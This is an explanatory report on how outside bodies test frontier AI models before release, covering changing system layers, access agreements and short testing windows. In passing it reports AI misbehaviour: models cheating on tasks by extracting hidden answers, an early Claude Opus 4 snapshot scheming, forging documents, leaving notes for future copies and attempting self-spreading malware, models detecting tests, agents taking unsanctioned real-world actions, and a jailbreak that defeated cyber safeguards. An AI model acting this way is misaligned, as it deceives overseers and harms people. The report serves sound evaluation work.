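# Evaluating AI Models While Their Developers Are Still Changing Them

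## What outside testers measure and which parts can change

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April 2026. In six hours of expert work, it developed an attack that defeated the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI acknowledged this in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the release.

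In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for an AI model's developer test the model. They may work for a government institute, such as UK AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or for a private organisation such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Much of the testing takes place shortly before release, while the developer is still changing the model. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before the system card appeared. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its first year, UK AISI described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considered the science too new to certify any system as safe. How long the snapshot stays accurate depends on which parts of the system the developer changes afterwards.

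### The layers of a deployed system

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the provider's software checks the account, may screen the question, adds standing instructions before it, sends everything to one of several models, may let that model search the web or run code, and screens the answer before returning it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how providers disclose changes after release, sorts changes to such a system into a model layer, a system layer around the model, and a surface layer, meaning the product or channel through which people reach it. Developers can change some parts much faster than others. The speeds given here are rough inferences from dated incidents and from how each part works.

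The model itself is the slowest part to change. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in training. Some of the protection against misuse is also trained into the weights. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests for help with deploying malware or stealing credentials. To change that behaviour, it has to train the model further and produce a new checkpoint, which probably takes days or weeks. Before release, an outsider learns of a new checkpoint only if the developer mentions it, and after release the main clue is the model's name.

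A model's name can be a snapshot identifier, which always refers to one fixed version, or an alias, which stays the same although the version behind it may change. For example, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* for its API (the interface through which other software calls a model), the alias chat-latest points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and the underlying snapshot will be "regularly updated". It is hard to tell from a name's format which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot identifier, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names in between. Even Abraham and Bucknall treat claude-sonnet-4-6 inconsistently, giving it as an example of an alias in one passage and describing the identifiers of that generation as immutable in another.

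Anthropic undertakes not to update the weights behind a snapshot identifier, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each piece of text from the model's probabilities) can also change while the identifier stays the same. If a model starts to behave differently under the same identifier, Anthropic advises suspecting the infrastructure.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text, is written in ordinary language, so a developer can change it in minutes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such change. On 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep most final responses to 100 words or fewer. After users complained about quality,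 Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line on 20 April. The API was unaffected, so a tester using it would have noticed nothing during those four days, while a tester using Claude Code would have measured slightly worse coding performance under the same model name. Outsiders generally cannot read production system prompts, so they have to infer such edits from the model's behaviour.

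Filters and monitors are separate programs, often models themselves, that read the main model's inputs and outputs. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out content about cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then places each response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. A developer can change the threshold for blocking without changing the main model's weights, presumably within hours.

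The developer decides whether outsiders can see a filter at work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its cyber and biology safeguards openly redirected users to a less powerful model, but its limits on help with frontier AI development weakened answers in a way "not visible to the user". Anthropic had disclosed this practice in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company decided about a day after release to make those limits visible too.

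Routing determines which model answers. On Anthropic's API, a customer can choose to have requests that the safety classifiers decline sent to another Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response names the model that served it. Anthropic sets the default substitute on its own servers, so it can change the substitute at will. Once a conversation has fallen back, later turns go straight to the substitute for about an hour without trying the original model again, so a test of a long conversation can end up measuring the substitute. Testers therefore need a record of which model produced each response, and UK AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, keeps one. Other routing is harder to detect, and Abraham and Bucknall could not measure load balancing at any provider they studied.

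Tools can change even during a single run. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let customers replace the tool list in a running agent session, and some replacements take effect at the next call to the model. Customers know about these changes because they make them, but it is much harder for them to notice when a provider changes its own search or code-execution service.

Account enforcement applies to individual users and can change at any moment. Accounts that reach certain cyber-risk thresholds at OpenAI may go to automated or human review, after which the company can apply stricter blocking or suspend the account, while verified defenders can get more permissive access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also describes training the model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company considers high-risk. Two people using the same model name on the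 same day may therefore be using different systems. Safeguard testers are likely to trigger this enforcement because they send malicious requests all day, unless the developer exempts their accounts.

A configuration is the combination of checkpoint, system prompt, safeguards, tools and settings being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, to include the conditions of the evaluation. Those conditions include the harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code through which the model works on a task.

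### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards reduced, while a safeguard test measures how hard the safeguards are to get past. Both may use the same hacking task, but they depend on different layers of the system.

Testers reduce a model's safeguards when measuring its capabilities because a refusal hides what the model can do. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page of the Inspect documentation, says that a refused task typically scores zero by default, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". A model that could have broken into a simulated network would get the same score as one that couldn't. Inspect has an option to raise an error when a model refuses, so that the tester can tell a refusal from a failure.

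For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both UK AISI and CAISI a checkpoint representative of the launch version and a reduced-refusal version. CAISI used the launch version for its cyber work and switched to the other when it met refusals. For SecureBio, OpenAI instead switched off the filters around the model, which does not remove refusals trained into the weights. Frequent refusals still limited SecureBio's analysis on one set of agentic biology tasks, in which the model works through several steps with tools.

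When refusals don't interfere, a capability result depends mainly on the weights, the tools, the harness and the amount of computation allowed. OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the computation budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A safeguard result depends on all the protective layers together, including the refusal training in the weights.

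Suppose a tester finds that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks with filters off, and that one jailbreak gets harmful answers to 40 of 50 requests with filters on. The developer then retrains the output filter. The hacking result is still valid because the filters were off during that test, but the jailbreak result applies only to the old filter, which is no longer in use. The table applies the same reasoning to the other layers.

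| What changes | Capability result, safeguards reduced | Safeguard result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Needs retesting | Needs retesting, because refusal training sits in the weights |
| System prompt | May shift, if the test used that prompt | May shift |
| Filters and monitors | Stands, if they were off during the test | No longer describes the current system |
| Routing | Stands, if the same model still answers | Doubtful, because another model may now answer |
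| Tools and reasoning settings | Needs retesting | May shift, because an attacker has different means |
| Account enforcement | Stands | Doubtful for attacks that need many attempts |

The results in the left-hand column depend on the condition stated there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that a monitor for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself may interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for an extended period, and that on the API the task then stops. If a capability tester leaves that monitor running, the result depends on it.

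### Three questions about a result

Evaluation validity is how well a result supports a specific claim about a specific system, so a score can't be valid in general. In UK AISI's tests, for example, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. This supports a claim about what the model can do against small, weakly defended networks once an attacker is inside, but it is very weak evidence of what a stranger could get from ChatGPT with the filters and account reviews in place.

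One can go wrong here in three separate ways, and it helps to ask about each in turn.

A measurement error can distort a test result even when the model being tested doesn't change. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

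A system can change during a test while keeping the same name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault in the way both models received images, without renaming them. OpenAI announced the fix and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, but a tester who ran visual tasks from 23 to 27 September and missed the notice would have averaged results from two different systems into one score.

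The system that outsiders test may differ from the one released. SecureBio noted that its checkpoints of GPT-5.5 "differ slightly from the deployed model" and planned to repeat its evaluations. The tested and released systems can also differ in access permissions, even when the weights are the same. The exploit-development results that OpenAI published for Astra reflect the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders, and "not the default production configuration". Outsiders can seldom confirm on their own that the two systems match, since Abraham and Bucknall found no provider among nine that lets them match the system it serves to the one in its safety report.

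Whether a model stayed the same during testing is a separate question from whether it was the version the developer released. A tester may carefully evaluate a checkpoint that never changed but was never released. A tester with access to the exact public product may still average results from before and after a midweek change.

### Why systems change during testing

The most obvious reason a model changes during outside testing is that its training isn't finished. Developers want outside findings before release, so testers get whatever checkpoint exists when they start. SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within eight days and singled out the later one as performing highly across its evaluations.

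Testing itself also leads to changes. When a safeguard tester reports a jailbreak and the developer closes it, the tester's success rate is out of date. Sometimes this process has no set end. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, in work that covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI described it as an ongoing collaboration that was not tied to a single launch. For Astra, OpenAI planned to have a rapid-response team investigate and address new findings around the clock. These fixes are good for the public, but they mean that the most useful safeguard findings tend to go out of date fastest.

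The people who run the service may also change it for reasons unrelated to the evaluation. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because long waits made the interface look frozen. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to discard old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug discarded it on every later turn, making the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had told users about the lower effort setting, but not about the bug, because nobody knew of it. The company's engineers at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and their own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem. Even with full access to the code, they needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

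## Access agreements between developers and testing bodies

Outside testers see only what the developer has agreed to show them, whereas Anthropic's engineers could search their own code for the bug in Claude Code. In Britain and the United States, developers grant this access voluntarily, and the public knows the terms mainly from announcements.

### Who tests before release

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and in February 2024 the institute reported that it had begun testing models before release. On 1 April, Britain and the United States signed an agreement for their institutes to test models jointly and share access to them. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations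 of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

Both governments then added partners. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and UK AISI reported that all of them include commitments to work with the institute. The institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and on 5 May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards. The same day, CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

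The American institute has since changed its name again, following President Trump's renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the same role, including voluntary agreements with developers.

The institutes differ greatly in funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the British government's backing for UK AISI at £360 million and CAISI's funding for the year at about $10 million. The British figure may cover several years, but the gap would still be large.

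State testers can draw on knowledge that private ones lack. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can use national security information to assess a model's risks. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part.

Private organisations also test models before release, among them METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, but their access has been less steady. METR, then named ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. Afterwards it seems to have had no special access for some time, according to the AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

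### What an agreement settles

An access agreement must first specify what the tester receives and when. CAISI's agreements cover testing both before and after a model's public release. NIST adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they do so more by custom than by obligation.

Testers need to see how a model's safeguards work. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the British institute AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists more fully what the two companies shared with the British and American institutes: several versions of their safety classifiers, the design of the safeguards, documented vulnerabilities,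 content policies and classifier scores. The scores can show testers how close a request came to the blocking threshold, while ordinary users learn only whether it went through.

Testers may also ask for the developer's own results, and the company can hand over full reports or much less. In one case, OpenAI gave METR only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. METR would have learned of an outright conflict, but not how OpenAI had tested the model or which version it had tested.

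The most detailed public terms on publication are those between Anthropic and METR, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out in October. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information, so readers should at least be able to learn that something is missing.

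The public accounts of the government agreements include no requirement that developers keep a system unchanged during testing or announce changes to it. Neither requirement appears in NIST's notice of 5 May or in UK AISI's description of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The signed texts may include them. NIST did say that CAISI's agreements allow the "flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements", which is a sensible aim but gives testers no assurance that a model will stay the same while they test it.

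Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that most developers were not transparent enough about versions, and did not keep the model and surrounding components such as filters stable enough, for researchers to reproduce results. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same model after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the work. Without a published rule, a testing body has to negotiate its own model freeze or change log.

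### Norms for time and depth of access

The European Union has gone furthest in specifying what testers should get. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code as treating at least 20 business days for evaluation as appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. In January 2026, they found no leading developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more time than that, and several evaluation periods had been far shorter.

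Evaluators must also have "appropriate" access to the model and to information about it. The Code allows three standards for appropriate access: best practice among developers, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. For monitoring after release, signatories must give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. When the risk and the evaluation method require it, evaluation teams should also get the system prompt, the training data, the test sets and past evaluation results.

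Four weeks is long enough to build a new test, find that it is broken, fix it and run it again. But the developer can also change the model in that time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the tested version may end up too different from the one the company releases. Unless the agreement also deals with such changes, a longer window improves the measurement but makes the results less likely to apply to the released model.

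The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, set "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations in its 2025 standard, AEF-1. One condition is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, system prompts, information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the Code makes clear when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and a tester could therefore disagree about what access is "sufficient".

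They propose a scale of three access levels, which they match to the Code's three standards. At the first level, testers have black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't look inside it. The second level adds grey-box access, a limited view of the model's internals, and the third adds white-box access, a full view.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
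|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests and answers, checkpoints from training, a reduced-refusal version, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, assurances about internal results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also further training on the tester's data, control of sampling, the probability of each token, filter responses | Also tool configurations, sampling settings, a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
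| AL3 | Also internal activations and full access to the filters | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. Even AL1 would help with a changing system, because a tester who has the system prompt and can switch off the filters can check whether a change in behaviour comes from the prompt or filters or from the model itself. At AL2, token probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples, which matters when a version may last only a few days.

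The paper that proposes the scale is inconsistent about testing time. It says testers at AL1 have too little time to rerun tests or design their own, but says elsewhere that a window of the same minimum length allows both. It infers current practice from public documents, so developers may privately give more or less access than it assumes, and it acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation. It reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

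Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and a list of successful attacks would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, audit trails and access through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers would mostly address these risks. They also propose a dedicated liaison, a practice they take from audits in other industries. When a system is still changing, this may be the least burdensome useful term in an agreement, because a named person can be responsible for telling the tester about changes.

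Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have white-box access because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with that ability could look harmless to anyone who reads only its answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt the same black-, grey- and white-box access tiers, and that security concerns should not block safety-critical tests.

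Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act. It can evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Signing the Code is still voluntary, but a signatory that gives its testers one week may now have to justify that decision to the Commission.

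### The interruptions of 2026

These norms did not govern what happened to the two government institutes in the summer and autumn of 2026. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order on AI into effect, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI has still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and in July it and UK AISI issued a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The pause seems to have applied mainly to reports on American models, the ones that CAISI sees before release.

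In July the Trump administration began deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models early, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Until then the companies had chosen these organisations themselves. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, and a White House official told it that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

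In the spring, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos for safety testing. In September, Anthropic did not give it the successor, Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

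The request came at a bad time for UK AISI. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the news broke, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took these to be the models concerned. An institute that must wait for another receives a later checkpoint and has less time to test it, or starts after release. Their results may then differ because they tested different versions, which undermines the main benefit of having two institutes.

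The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of an 11 October Telegraph report that said American developers could again share models with the British before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by the time of publication, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request.

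UK AISI could not have run its full set of tests in September even without the request, because it had itself paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. During tests on 25–28 July, AI agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), and identified no resulting harm. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of its evaluations. It resumed most of its work in the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer that wanted those cyber results before a September release would have had to delay the release or proceed without them.

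### Embedded assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders access that lasts longer than a single test. On 15 October Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

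OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two build tools for understanding AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay gives the company time to fix a fault before attackers learn of it, but the finding may be out of date when it appears.

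Continuous access helps an assessor keep track of a model that is still changing. A tester with a four-week window learns of a new checkpoint only if someone mentions it. An embedded assessor may hear about it from the people who trained it, and may be able to look up when a filter changed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded teams should help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. This lets assessors observe the period when most of the changes happen, but does not prevent those changes.

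METR now works inside both companies, which adds to a concern Charnock and colleagues raised in January that an evaluator reviewing several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company, and has no authority there that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The October terms answer part of the objection, since Anthropic gave up real power by giving up any veto over the report. They do not answer the point about revocation. Anthropic gave the access voluntarily, while the bank examiners to whom it compared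 METR do not depend on the bank's goodwill.

### Voluntary or statutory terms

The best argument for voluntary terms is how much access developers have given under them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the two institutes classifier scores and lists of known vulnerabilities, and Charnock and colleagues count that kind of access as state of the art under the Code, above its minimum. A company that fears a regulator may share only what the law requires. Voluntary terms can also change as fast as the models do. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament in July that UK AISI already had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, though Narayan did not rule out legislation.

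A law would also have to specify what must be tested. eWeek notes that a British requirement would need to specify whether it covers only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. That definition would determine which changes require a new test. When the United States was considering mandatory reviews in the spring of 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards CAISI would apply even in its voluntary reviews.

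One argument for requiring access by statute is that voluntary access is easily lost. METR's early access seems to have lapsed after 2023, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to put UK AISI's access in doubt. A British statute would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a legal reason to refuse that request.

A British duty that applied to models on sale in Britain might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. No developer started any of the year's three interruptions. The US government limited CAISI's reports and asked for first place in the queue, and UK AISI stopped its own cyber tests. A statute that bound only developers would have left CAISI's reports unpublished.

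A legal minimum could address gaps in access agreements by giving testers a fixed number of days with a named version and requiring the developer to tell them promptly when anything in the configuration changes. These rules would not require a regulator to decide what counts as a safe model, and developers could still offer deeper access by agreement. The 20-day norm in the EU Code comes closest so far, but it covers only the length of the test and does not require the system to stay the same during that time.

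## Short testing windows and unfinished checkpoints

Outside testers have usually had between three working days and about three weeks with a new model before its release, less than the EU Code's 20 business days. Many tested a checkpoint that the developer then trained further. Developers tend to finish a model just before releasing it, so testers can seldom have both plenty of time and the final version.

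### Early access and late access

Testers who start early can report a dangerous behaviour while the developer still has time to train it out of the model, but that training produces a new checkpoint, which they may never see. Starting late lets them measure the model that the public will get, though mostly with existing tests. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less tend to find only the obvious problems.

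A serious finding just before launch also forces the developer to either delay the launch or fix the fault afterwards. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked GPT-5's safeguards for 80 hours over one week in 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on some of the weaknesses at release and planned to strengthen the system later.

Early access therefore suits testers looking for faults the developer can fix, while late access suits those who have to say what the released model can do. In one case of early access, four private organisations began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026, five weeks before the system card appeared, and OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company had mitigated all their findings by launch.

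For some risks, testing a model even a month before release is late. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before launch. It pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can be misused inside the company or stolen from it long before the public gets it. METR wanted developers to assess these risks before or during training.

METR left a margin in its conclusions about GPT-5 to account for the model being unfinished. It judged GPT-5 unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to sustain itself outside human control, and added that both judgements would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR's main measure, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, rose from an hour and a half to two and a quarter hours between those two models.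 A conclusion with a margin still holds for a new checkpoint if the checkpoint improves by less than the margin. This works well while models are far below the level of concern. Closer to that level, the margin shrinks and the exact version tested matters much more.

An early checkpoint can also help a tester repair the test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, METR read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found that faulty tasks had caused some of the failures. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised its estimate for the model from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It raised the estimate for GPT-5 by about the same proportion, 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. Finding broken tasks remains useful when the model changes, because they are broken for every checkpoint.

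Having the final checkpoint doesn't guarantee a usable result either. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. A tester who first discovers the cheating in the last week before launch probably doesn't have time to write tasks that block the shortcuts.

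### Documented testing windows

The table draws on system cards, METR's reports, and a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen. That list is the only source for the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 testing windows. It quotes Anthropic's system cards, but miclchen compiled it with an AI model and only spot-checked the entries. A dash means that the information is missing from the row's source. The release dates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are the dates of their system cards.

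| Model | Tester | Version received | Time | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days | 27 February 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | First checkpoint on 10 July | 3 weeks of work | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Early snapshot, on 22 September | Under a week | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | First checkpoint on 4 November | 2 weeks | 19 November 2025 |
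| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | – | 8 days | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | 1 week | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | 1 week | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January | – | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days | 23 April 2026 |
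| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI | Representative launch checkpoint and reduced-refusal version | – | 23 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | – | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints and "railfree" version | – | 9 July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | – | – | 22 September 2026 |

"Railfree" is OpenAI's word and seems to mean a version that refuses less. The time column mixes days of access with days of work, because accounts differ in which they give. As miclchen points out, a tester who gets access seven days before launch doesn't necessarily have seven days to test. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5, for instance, included at least two or three days of attacks on the model.

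The missing details make it hard to say whether testing windows are getting shorter. OpenAI's two 2026 system cards describe the kind of checkpoint a tester had more precisely than METR's GPT-4.5 report does, but they mostly omit how long the tester had it. Even less is public about the models of autumn 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic, under the model's release date, but doesn't give the version tested or the number of days.

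In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months, and that some testers had less than a week with o3. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that testing had lasted six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. A former employee objected that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster, and that the checkpoints it tested were practically the same as the released models.

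Other evidence supports the fall from months to weeks. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch. In a later survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside tester had to o3 was more than two weeks. That is compatible with the newspaper's account, since other testers could have had less than a week. OpenAI also said that testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

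The windows haven't kept shrinking since then. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks that summer, and the attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards lasted over a month. OpenAI's point about near-identical checkpoints is harder to assess from outside.

### Three tests of unfinished models

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the model, publicly or inside the company, because it found that the snapshot schemed and deceived so often when deception would help it reach a goal. The snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware.

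Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, and blamed most of it on a fault that made the snapshot far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. Anthropic had mistakenly left out training data meant to prevent this, and it trained later versions to resist such instructions. Many of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, which is the kind of instruction that exposed the fault.

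Apollo did not formally repeat its tests on the released model. Anthropic concluded that its fixes had worked based on its own tests and the similarity between Apollo's findings and its own. That is reasonable evidence, and early access was useful because it let Anthropic correct the fault before release. But Apollo's finding was about an unreleased version, so readers had to rely on the company selling the released model for assurance that the fixes had worked. If Apollo had rerun even a few of its worst scenarios on the final checkpoint, readers would have had an independent check.

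Apollo had the opposite difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left eight working days between the second checkpoint and the release, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than these dates imply.

Apollo's preliminary tests of Opus 4.6 found no glaring misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo had already raised this problem, called evaluation awareness, about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. Apollo expected that developing new experiments to get around it would take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

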